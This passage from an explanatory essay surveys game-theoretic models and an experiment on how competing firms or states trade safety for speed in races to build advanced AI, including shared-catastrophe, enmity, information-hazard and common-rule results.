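A loser harm of 30 raises the stake by a third, as it did in the contests over effort. It raises the risk by only a fifth, because extra risk also endangers the prize. A shared loss makes firms more careful, but not nearly as careful as they would like each other to be. To bring the risk down to 1% without loser harm, the shared loss L would have to be 4,365, almost fifty times the prize.

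The harm to bystanders, B, does not appear in the formula, just as it had no effect on effort. If an accident does 600 of harm to outsiders, they lose 200 on average in the first row of the table and 240 in the second. Fear of a rival's victory therefore adds 40 to their average loss, even though that victory would not have hurt them.

Both firms would gain from a common rule. If each halved its risk from one third to one sixth, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 30 to 37.5. Halving the risk again would raise the payoff further, so the best common risk is as close to zero as possible.

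That last result depends on a simplification in the model, which is that risk only improves a firm's position, so nobody loses anything when both firms slow down together. In reality care also delays the prize. Suppose the technology could arrive now with a risk of one third, each halving of that risk takes another year, and each year of waiting reduces the technology's benefits and harms by a tenth. The two firms together would expect 60 now, 67.5 after one year and 66.8 after two, so they would do best to wait one year and accept a risk of one sixth. If an accident also does 90 of harm to outsiders, the best choice for everyone together is to wait two years and accept a risk of one twelfth. When care causes delay, the best risk for everyone is therefore above zero, and unlike the firms' own choice it depends on B.

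The formula for the chance of winning was also chosen for convenience. It gives a firm with a risk of 2% twice the chance of a firm with a risk of 1%, although one more percentage point of risk might save hardly any time. The firms are also equally skilled, so only a difference in care makes one likelier to win.

### Skill, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a random capability x between 0 and some maximum µ. Each chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety, and the team with the highest x − s wins. A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it beats a more capable and more careful team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.7, which scores 0.2.

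The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the stake in this model, V + h, divided by the gap between a team's own success and a disaster, V + L, so it grows with loser harm. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

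The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 5, a team that draws a low capability can seldom catch up that way, but if µ is 0.5, recklessness decides most races.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning at the rate 1/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because enmity matters only if the AI works. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting se/µ equal to 1/n gives

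s = µ / (en)

or complete safety when µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, which means disaster four times in five.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, the teams with less skill take greater risks. A team with capability x chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1)

up to the limit of complete safety. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.3.

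If every team has full information, skill matters only through the gap D between the best two teams. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, so winning would be worth about s − D to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. These are equal when s = D/e, and any higher level of safety would give the runner-up a reason to overtake. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead therefore chooses a safety of only 0.2.

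The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
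| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. The last two rows show an exception. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that fragmentation raises the danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and care slows everyone's arrival.

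In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which knowing more makes people worse off. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on the race. When capability matters a lot, a team that knows only its own takes risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams happen to be weak. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often.

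Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model but does not always remove it. With two teams, µ = 1 and each team knowing its own capability, the chance of disaster approaches one third as enmity approaches zero. The teams then hardly mind who succeeds, but a team that took more care would lose to a less skilled and less careful one, so each keeps its safety low to prevent that. In the other two cases the danger disappears.

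### When luck helps to decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that even the smallest lead wins, as in an all-pay auction. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which the outcome depends partly on luck. The more decisive the race, the more a lead raises a state's chance of winning. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners brings a bigger advantage.

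They also find that two states compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut their safety drastically if they learn they are close. In an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they treat the rule in *Racing to the Precipice* as the extreme case of infinite decisiveness. Near that extreme, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. As luck matters more, private knowledge becomes more dangerous, because states that know they are far apart have little reason to take risks, while states that know only their own strength still do.

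Even in the original model, the order is less fixed than this contrast suggests. In the table, public knowledge is the safer of the two when µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. Whether to advise keeping capabilities secret or publishing them therefore depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much skill and luck count.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the 2022 version, the chance of a disaster depends on a weighted sum of both sides' safety. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety gets more weight, because the loser tends to be the less capable side, which cuts more corners, and because each side can rely on the other's care to protect it. This may be the more realistic case for AI, because a system that comes second can still do damage.

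### Waiting until the technology is safe

Teams in these models choose their safety once, whereas real developers can wait, learn how to control a technology, and deploy it later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide in every period whether to wait or deploy. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance at the end of a period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely and is sure to win unless its rival also reaches that level or deploys first.

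A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which again stands for enmity and is below 1. Both states therefore fear a disaster more than defeat, but they may still deploy too early.

Suppose two states are level, neither is at the top, and both plan to wait until one has mastered the technology. Each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. If one tries the weaker version instead, the attempt ends the race with probability q, which includes a probability d of ending it through a disaster. Ending the race removes the expected loss of e/2, but a disaster brings a loss of 1, so the attempt is worthwhile if eq is greater than 2d. If an attempt ends the race one time in five and causes a disaster one time in a hundred, waiting is unstable when enmity is above 0.1.

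Better safety research can make this race more dangerous. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and deploying the weaker version carries a 5% chance of disaster. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 22% chance, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait while one is ahead and use only the weaker version if they draw level. Their assumptions imply that the race then ends in disaster about 4% of the time.

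If engineers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 15%, both states deploy it immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 16%. Even a cut to 5% would leave the chance of disaster slightly above 5%. Both states had held back because of the higher risk, and they stop holding back once it falls, although the danger remains. Economists call this response risk compensation.

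The comparison assumes that the states always settle on the safest equilibrium available, but they might not. If they would have deployed the powerful version at a risk of 22% anyway, the improvement would have made them safer. The improvement also helps when enmity is so high that both states would deploy regardless.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* and *Racing to the Precipice* differ on when a race is most dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* with public capabilities, a narrow lead is most dangerous because the leader's safety is proportional to its lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can wait, a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one only if enmity is moderate or the state behind has little chance of winning early. Under those conditions, the state behind waits until it catches up, and the race then becomes riskier. If enmity is high and the state behind has a fair chance,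 it gambles on a technology that it barely understands. It becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same power from a version that it understands better.

A third country that wanted to make the race safer would thus have to know whether to help the trailing state or hold it back. Stafford and colleagues advise against relying on either and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk.

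They also consider accidents that hurt only the state that deploys, and find the same pattern. They point out that the harm a winner does to the loser is enough to make both take risks that leave both worse off. Shared accidents add another motive, since a state may deploy early to end the race before a careless rival can deploy. This can make a leader reckless too, even though the leader has more to gain by waiting.

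These results assume that the race ends permanently and that the technology becomes perfectly safe at a final stage of knowledge. Most of them still hold when Stafford and colleagues drop the second assumption. In their model, states cannot choose how much to spend on research, so they can respond to danger only by deploying earlier or later, not by increasing their effort.

### An experiment on an imaginary AI race

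Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 paid participants through the website Prolific. Many ran out of time or failed a comprehension test on the rules, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid slightly more per round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

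A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance. Losers faced no setback. After every round, both players saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

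Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect 61 units if the maximum setback risk were 10%, 27 if it were 60% and 7 if it were 90%. Mutual safety is therefore better for both players except under the 10% maximum, but it is not stable. A player whose rival always chooses Safe can win a nine-round race by half a step with a single Unsafe choice, which carries a setback risk of only 10% even under the 90% maximum.

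From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time under the 10% maximum, 55.8% under the 60% maximum and 56.4% under the 90% maximum. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later. Its participants chose Unsafe significantly more often in a direct comparison, although one chart caption in the paper reverses the direction. The groups also differed in other ways, including nationality. In the 10% group, 67 of 97 participants were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. Regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics show no significant difference between the groups.

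A test of each person's general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's last move. In the fullest regression, which also accounts for a player's first choice, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 when the player had chosen Safe. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time.

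Race position had a less consistent effect than the paper's title suggests. A chart in the paper shows that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but in the regressions the effect of position depends on what both players chose in the previous round. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the coefficients imply that being one step further ahead lowers that figure to about 43% if both players had just chosen Safe, but raises it to about 55% if both had just chosen Unsafe.

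The evidence that falling behind encourages risk is strongest among pairs who have been playing safe, but even there it is weak. The coefficient is barely significant in the fullest regression and not significant when the player's first choice is left out. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed, and they caution that the coefficients do not show causation, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

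Every group also had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increases risk-taking. It does show that people took large risks when a rival could overtake them, and that greater danger to themselves restrained them little or not at all. But a £2 prize does not represent the stakes for a company or a state well, and companies do not usually leave such decisions to one person.

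A setback cost the winner its earnings, but neither the rival nor anyone else lost anything. In terms of the two-firm model, there was no shared loss and no harm to bystanders, so the experiment does not test whether people take more care when an accident would harm strangers. Participants also had no reason to hurry to stop a careless rival from causing a disaster that would hurt them too.

### Steeper prizes and real accidents

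If the stake drives risk-taking, contests that give more to the winner and less to everyone else should produce more gambling. For example, if ten contestants all score 50 for certain, each has a one-in-ten chance of the only prize. Suppose one switches to a method that scores 100 one time in five and 0 otherwise. Its average score falls from 50 to 20, but its chance of winning doubles to 20%. If everyone except the lowest scorer received an equal prize, a contestant who took the same gamble would lose the prize four times in five.

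In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) models contestants who choose a spread of possible results, as a laboratory does when it picks a mix of safe and speculative projects, and who pay more for better spreads. He proves that, for a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes make results better on average and also riskier. Riskier results need not mean more accidents, since a laboratory whose bold project fails may hurt nobody else.

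Laboratory evidence suggests the same. Fernández Domingos and Han's review of earlier experiments reports that people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all, when their chance of winning is low, and when risk improves their position relative to others. How much more risk they take depends on the rules, their rank and whether they have won or lost before. Participants in such experiments mostly gamble with their own payments, so the results provide little evidence of how willing people are to endanger others.

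Outside the laboratory, governments have sometimes accepted danger from weapons in return for a better chance of beating a rival. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they could not reach him. He knew that a foolish act down the chain of command could start a nuclear war. Because he kept the decision secret, it could not have deterred an invasion. Its purpose was apparently to improve the chances of winning a war.

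They also cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the American military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets. That number does not measure the effect of rivalry, because the military would have had many accidents while expanding its air force and training new pilots even without an enemy close behind in aircraft design. Separating the two causes would require a comparison with a similar expansion under less pressure.

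The atomic bomb is another awkward case. Before the first test, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues found this improbable, though some kept worrying until the test. The United States continued partly because it feared a German bomb, which fits the idea that people accept danger when a rival might win. But Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Momentum, secrecy or the wish to use such an expensive weapon could explain that behaviour as well as a race could.

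Cases like these show that governments sometimes trade safety for advantage, but not how much the danger increases as the gap between the prizes for winning and losing widens. A better test would compare accidents across similar contests with different prizes, such as motor races in which the winner's share of the money varies. Because faster drivers may choose the richer races, and those races may be on more dangerous tracks, the comparison would have to follow the same drivers on the same tracks as the prizes changed.

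## Disasters that also strike the contestants

An accident bad enough to ruin the public might also ruin the firm that caused it, along with its rivals. In the two-firm precaution model, a shared loss as large as the prize lowered the risk each firm accepted from one third to one fifth. In one model of the race to build advanced AI, rivals ignore a shared disaster however large it is, while in another a great enough danger stops the race. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about whether one contestant can prevent the disaster by holding back.

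### Which losses count in a choice

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to start up a new kind of reactor. If it goes ahead, the region will have an accident with probability p. If it holds back, the probability is q, which may be above zero because a rival can build a reactor too. An accident costs the firm L either way, so by going ahead the firm adds this much to its expected losses:

(p − q) × L

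Let the loss be 150 and the chance that the firm's own reactor fails be one third. What the firm adds then depends on its rival:

| What the rival does | p | q | Expected loss the firm adds by going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never builds | 1/3 | 0 | 50 |
| Builds an equally risky reactor in any case | 5/9 | 1/3 | 33.3 |
| Builds an equally risky reactor only if the firm holds back | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
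| Builds a worse one (risk 1/2) only if the firm holds back | 1/3 | 1/2 | −25 |

If the rival would build an equally risky reactor in the firm's place, the firm expects the same loss whether or not it builds. The loss therefore doesn't affect its decision, even if the firm fully believes in the danger, and the same would be true if the loss were 150 million. People reason the same way about harm to strangers when they say that someone else would do it anyway, but here the firm will suffer the harm itself.

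The loss did not cancel out in the two-firm precaution model because each firm chose its own project's risk and so could make an accident less likely.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two rivals, which may be states or firms, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. The first to deploy ends the race and pays a cost c. Its system works safely with probability 1 − r, and it then takes the whole prize V. With probability r the system escapes control and costs each rival L. The two therefore expect

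leader: (1 − r)V − rL − c

follower: −rL

The follower deploys nothing but bears the same expected loss, rL. Subtracting one line from the other leaves (1 − r)V − c, so each rival would rather lead than follow whenever

V > c / (1 − r)

The size of the disaster does not appear in this condition, and Tan calls its disappearance the cancellation effect. It does appear in the condition for leading to bring an expected gain:

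V > (c + rL) / (1 − r)

Take a prize of 90, a deployment cost of 20 and a risk of one third:

| Shared loss (L) | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading | Prize at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 | −20 | 40 | 60 |
| 150 | −10 | −50 | 40 | 105 |
| 600 | −160 | −200 | 40 | 330 |

With a shared loss of 150, the leader loses 10 on average, but the follower loses 50. Tan argues that both rivals will then race to deploy even though each expects a loss. He calls the range of prizes where this happens, here from 30 to 105, the suicide region. A larger disaster raises the top of the range but not the bottom. It therefore doesn't make the rivals more eager to deploy, but more of their deployments have a negative expected payoff.

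Tan's proofs contain two slips, one in the algebra for when the region exists and one in a sign, but neither undermines the result. If the winner takes everything, the region exists for any shared loss. If the follower keeps a share s of the value of a safe system, with s below one half, the region exists when the expected loss rL exceeds cs / (1 − 2s). In the example with a share of 10%, this threshold is 2.5.

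Tan also assumes that the risk falls the longer the rivals study safety before anyone deploys. If more research cut the risk from one third to one sixth, the leader's expected payoff would rise from −10 to 30, and the two rivals' combined expected payoff would rise from −60 to 5. But a rival that waited for this improvement might see the other deploy first. Tan does not work out how long either would wait, because his thresholds compare payoffs only at the moment of deployment.

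As support, Tan notes that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. But rivals who thought the warnings were exaggerated would also have sped up, so this history does not show that a shared loss cancelled out in either country's reasoning.

### When the rival might wait as well

The comparison between leading and following leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If nobody does, there is no accident or cost, and each rival gets 0, which is better than the −10 it expects from leading. The table gives one rival's payoffs when the shared loss is 150. If both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first, so each expects −30, the average of −10 from leading and −50 from following.

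| | The other waits | The other tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −50 |
| Try to deploy | −10 | −30 |

If one rival waits, the other gets 10 more by waiting than by trying to deploy. If one rival tries to deploy, the other gets 20 more by trying too than by waiting. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both wait, and both rivals prefer that both wait.

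A rival that is unsure whether the other will try to deploy has to weigh both columns. With a shared loss of 150, it should try to deploy if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above one third. With a shared loss of 300 the chance must be above 75%, with 600 above 89%, and with 6,000 above 99%. A larger disaster therefore restrains any rival that has some doubt about the other's intentions, and it has no influence only when each is certain that the other will try to deploy.

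Tan acknowledges that his result depends on this expectation. He contrasts his game with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from an accident exceeds the advantage of moving first. He argues that their model describes rivals deciding whether to start a race, while in his the race is under way and the other side is assumed to accelerate. He also accepts that a firm sure that its rival could not yet deploy would again deploy only if it expected to gain, which in the example requires a prize of at least 105.

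The same assumption explains a contrast that Tan draws with nuclear deterrence. For a state considering a first strike, his threshold is (c + rL) / (1 − r), where r is the chance that the strike fails to disarm the enemy. This threshold rises with the cost of war, and its formula is the same as the leader's break-even formula in the AI race. The nuclear threshold includes the disaster because Tan assumes that a state that does not strike stays at peace, whereas a rival that does not deploy AI suffers the consequences of the other's deployment. Tan thinks the assumptions differ because nuclear powers can retaliate and the loser of an AI race cannot. The model takes the rivals' beliefs as given, so it does not test whether AI rivals are really so sure of each other.

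### A rival that thinks itself safer

Contestants may not think that they are equally dangerous. Suppose A's system would have a risk of one third, and A believes that B's would have a risk of one half. If A expects B to deploy unless A does so first, the advantage of leading becomes

(1 − r_A)V − c + (r_B − r_A)L

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It adds 25 to A's advantage of 40 when the shared loss is 150, and 100 when the shared loss is 600. The shared loss no longer cancels out, and the more A fears the disaster, the more A wants to be first. At a shared loss of 120 the premium equals the cost of deployment, and above that A would rather deploy a worthless system than let B go first.

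The three owners who each thought their own plant was clean and their rivals' plants were dirty made a similar mistake. When two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and both have an extra reason to hurry.

The shared loss also discourages a contestant that knows it is the more dangerous one from trying to win. If B agrees with A's estimates, it gains 45 − 20 = 25 from leading, before counting the disaster, but raises the expected shared loss by L/6, so it would rather let A win if L is above 150. Accurate estimates would therefore favor the safer rival, and the harm comes from contestants who overestimate how careful they are.

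Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have justified their companies' speed by citing the need to influence safety standards or to offer an alternative to less trustworthy developers. A company that cared only about the prize could say the same, so the statements are weak evidence of what drives the companies.

### Three labs that each count a third of the danger

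In Tan's game, a single system determines what happens to everyone, and a contestant's choices affect only whether that system is its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies, or labs, that each choose how fast to develop their own system. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that slows down makes its own system safer but not the others', so the shared loss only partly cancels out of its choice of speed.

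Gan's model covers the period between the arrival of an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge matters more than the extra time, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by nearly two thirds.

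Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, which is commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5. Suppose, using Gan's proportions, that the prize is worth 90 and each lab's other business is worth 30. When the labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so each stands to lose an expected 60 in a catastrophe. If one lab delays by a month, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected earnings by 1.5. The delay also postpones everything the lab hopes to earn, which lowers their value by 0.25% of 60, or 0.15. In total, the lab loses 1.65, or 2.75% of what it has at stake.

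The lab will therefore delay only if that cuts the danger to its own stake by at least 2.75%. But one lab's delay removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three. The labs stop slowing down when another month of delay by all of them would cut the danger by 3 × 2.75 = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3% and calls the racing hurdle. Equivalently, each lab's speed endangers three equal stakes, and the lab counts only its own.

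Under a common rule, all the labs delay together and nobody's chance of winning changes. The only cost is the 0.25% a month from postponing the payoff, so the labs accept any further month that cuts the danger by more than that. The racing hurdle has three parts:

- 0.25% is the cost of postponement, which a common rule counts too.
- 0.50% is added because each lab counts only a third of the danger when it weighs that cost.
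- 7.5% is added because a head start improves a lab's chance of winning.

Danger here means cumulative hazard, the monthly chances of a catastrophe added up over the whole period. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability that the catastrophe happens at some point. A cut of 8.3% takes 0.083 off the total, which lowers that probability to about 73%. Racing labs would refuse another month's delay if it reduced danger by slightly less than this, while labs under a common rule would keep delaying for less than a thirtieth of that reduction.

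Gan calculates what the labs would do if either force, or both, disappeared:

| Does speed improve the chance of winning? | Does each lab count the danger to all three? | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No (racing) | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| No | No | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| No | Yes (same as a common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

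The research shares fall so far because Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months. A lab that halves its share from 50% to 25% takes only about four months longer. To lengthen the period from 18 months to the 69 months under the common rule, labs have to devote almost nothing to capability research.

The share of the risk attributed to the contest for the prize depends on whether one first removes the advantage of speed or first makes each lab count the danger to all three. If speed stops helping a lab to win, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total fall to 6% when both changes are made. If each lab first counts the danger to all three, the chance falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the advantage of speed then lowers it from 33% to 6%, which is only 39% of the total fall.

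Both figures are correct because the two forces multiply. The 7.5% that Gan attributes to the contest is the 2.5% that a month's head start is worth to a lab, tripled because the lab ignores two thirds of the danger. Removing either force therefore also removes part of the other's contribution. The average over the two orders of removal is 65%, but no single percentage describes what the contest alone contributes.

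### How much the scenario decides

Gan's numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate the risk from any real lab. The 18 months, the 75% and the amount by which a pause for safety research lowers the risk all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. Gan then assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and chooses the contest strength that makes this an equilibrium. The 7.5% is thus what remains after the other two forces have accounted for as much of the labs' assumed speed as they can, and it does not measure how strongly real labs respond to the prospect of commercial leadership.

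If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle is 1.7% and a common rule would leave a 3.8% chance of catastrophe. The contest then explains 69% of the fall from 25% to 3.8% if it is the first force removed and 20% if it is the second. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would go faster than Gan assumes even if speed did not raise their chance of winning, so there is nothing for the contest to explain.

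These results also depend on delay making the labs safer. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. If the period between the two milestones lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, labs never choose to spend half their computing power on research, however strong the contest. They do better by either slowing almost to a stop or spending as much as they can.

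One result does not depend on the 75% figure. In the main scenario, when speed earns no prize, the shared danger leads the labs to take 55 months instead of 18, even though each still counts only a third of that danger. So in Gan's model, unlike Tan's, the prospect of a common disaster deters the labs, and they race because the incentive to win outweighs that deterrent. If the danger were greater and the contest no more intense, they would slow down.

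### When danger can end the race

Gan's labs each choose one speed for the whole period, so none can respond when another slows down. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace that is slower than the firms' top speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it is zero while that firm stays level with it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

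A numerical example, with proportions from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples and years added for illustration, shows how the firms compare their options. At top speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety advances at half the top speed, and firms discount future profits by 30% a year. While the leading firm is ahead of safety, there is a constant yearly chance of disaster.

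If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 20 − 10 = 10% a year. If both keep to the pace of safety, profits grow by 5%. Slowing together therefore costs each firm 5 points of growth and removes the danger, which is a good bargain if the chance of disaster is above 5% a year. A firm that slows alone gives up 10 points of growth, because its own progress halves while its rival's continues to hurt it. These two costs divide the possible dangers into three ranges:

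| Yearly chance of disaster when ahead of safety | What firms level with safety can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race; they cannot keep permanently to the safe pace |
| 5% to 10% | Either race or keep to the safe pace |
| Above 10% | Keep to the safe pace; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Between 5% and 10%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, as it did when Tan's rivals could also wait. If the chance of disaster is 9% a year, keeping to the safe pace is worth 4 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth about 3.4, so both prefer the safe pace. Yet a firm facing a rival that will always race gains little by slowing down, because the danger returns once the rival catches up and runs ahead, whatever the firm does.

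Above 10%, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. While it is ahead, it alone determines the danger, so it can remove the danger completely until the rival catches up. Because a disaster would end both firms' profits, that brief safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up.

Even a high danger does not always stop the race, because firms may already be far ahead of safety research when they consider slowing down. If they pause, the danger from their existing systems continues until safety research catches up. With a 12% chance of disaster a year, two equally advanced firms would pause if safety research needed less than about 22 months to catch up. If it needed longer, they would keep racing indefinitely, because they would lose too much growth during the pause while still being exposed to disaster.

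Secrecy also makes restraint harder. In one version of the model, a firm's new systems stay hidden until it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and the rival then starts racing too late to take that lead away. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if the chance of disaster is below 5% a year, firms cannot keep to the safe pace at any delay. At 6% they can if the delay is less than about ten months, at 9% if it is less than about six years, and above 10% however long it is.

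### Why the conclusions differ

The three models all include a disaster that strikes every contestant, but a contestant's restraint has different effects in each.

| | Does one contestant's restraint reduce the danger? | Can rivals respond to it? | Effect of a greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | No, an equally risky rival deploys instead | No | None, unless rivals differ in care |
| Gan | Yes, but only the part from its own system | No, each lab chooses one speed | Labs slow down if the contest stays the same |
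| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, while it is in the lead | Yes, at any moment | Can end the race |

How well each model fits AI depends on how the danger arises. Tan's game is the closest if a single deployment could give one developer permanent control, because a rival would have no time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better if developers release a series of systems, each a little more dangerous than the last, because they can see whether others are slowing down and adjust. However, developers often keep their most advanced systems private for a while, which weakens the fit. Gan's model fits if several companies develop dangerous systems side by side and any of them could cause an accident.

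In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can make everyone safe because its only rival is behind it. If several firms were at the frontier, one firm slowing down would achieve much less, because the others would still be ahead of safety.

### Dividing the industry among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attribute the danger of a fragmented industry to how firms use resources such as computing power and skilled staff. When the same total is split among more firms, each devotes a larger share of what it has to speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and is more likely to cause a disaster when it succeeds.

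Wioletta Dziuda and her two co-authors find that a firm that achieves artificial general intelligence expects to gain from it only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving it has a negative expected value, but firms still race to do so. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that if a catastrophe happens, firms outside the market are "affected anyway", so they may as well take part and hope to win.

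This could happen, for example, with a prize of 90 and a shared loss of 150. Winning then has a positive expected payoff only if the accident risk is below 37.5%. If a few firms accept a risk of 30%, the winner expects 63 − 45 = 18. If many firms drive the risk up to 50%, the winner expects 45 − 75 = −30. Each firm still prefers to win, because it would expect −75 if it lost to an equally reckless rival. The shared loss cancels out of the comparison between winning and losing, as in Tan's game, but here competition itself has raised the risk until the winner expects a loss.

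The critical number also determines whether giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer. Extra resources always bring the technology sooner, but they make the outcome safer only when there are few enough firms for winning to be worthwhile. With more firms, they make it more dangerous. UChicago Harris reports the researchers' view that a few developers with ample computing power may therefore be safer than a few kept short of it.

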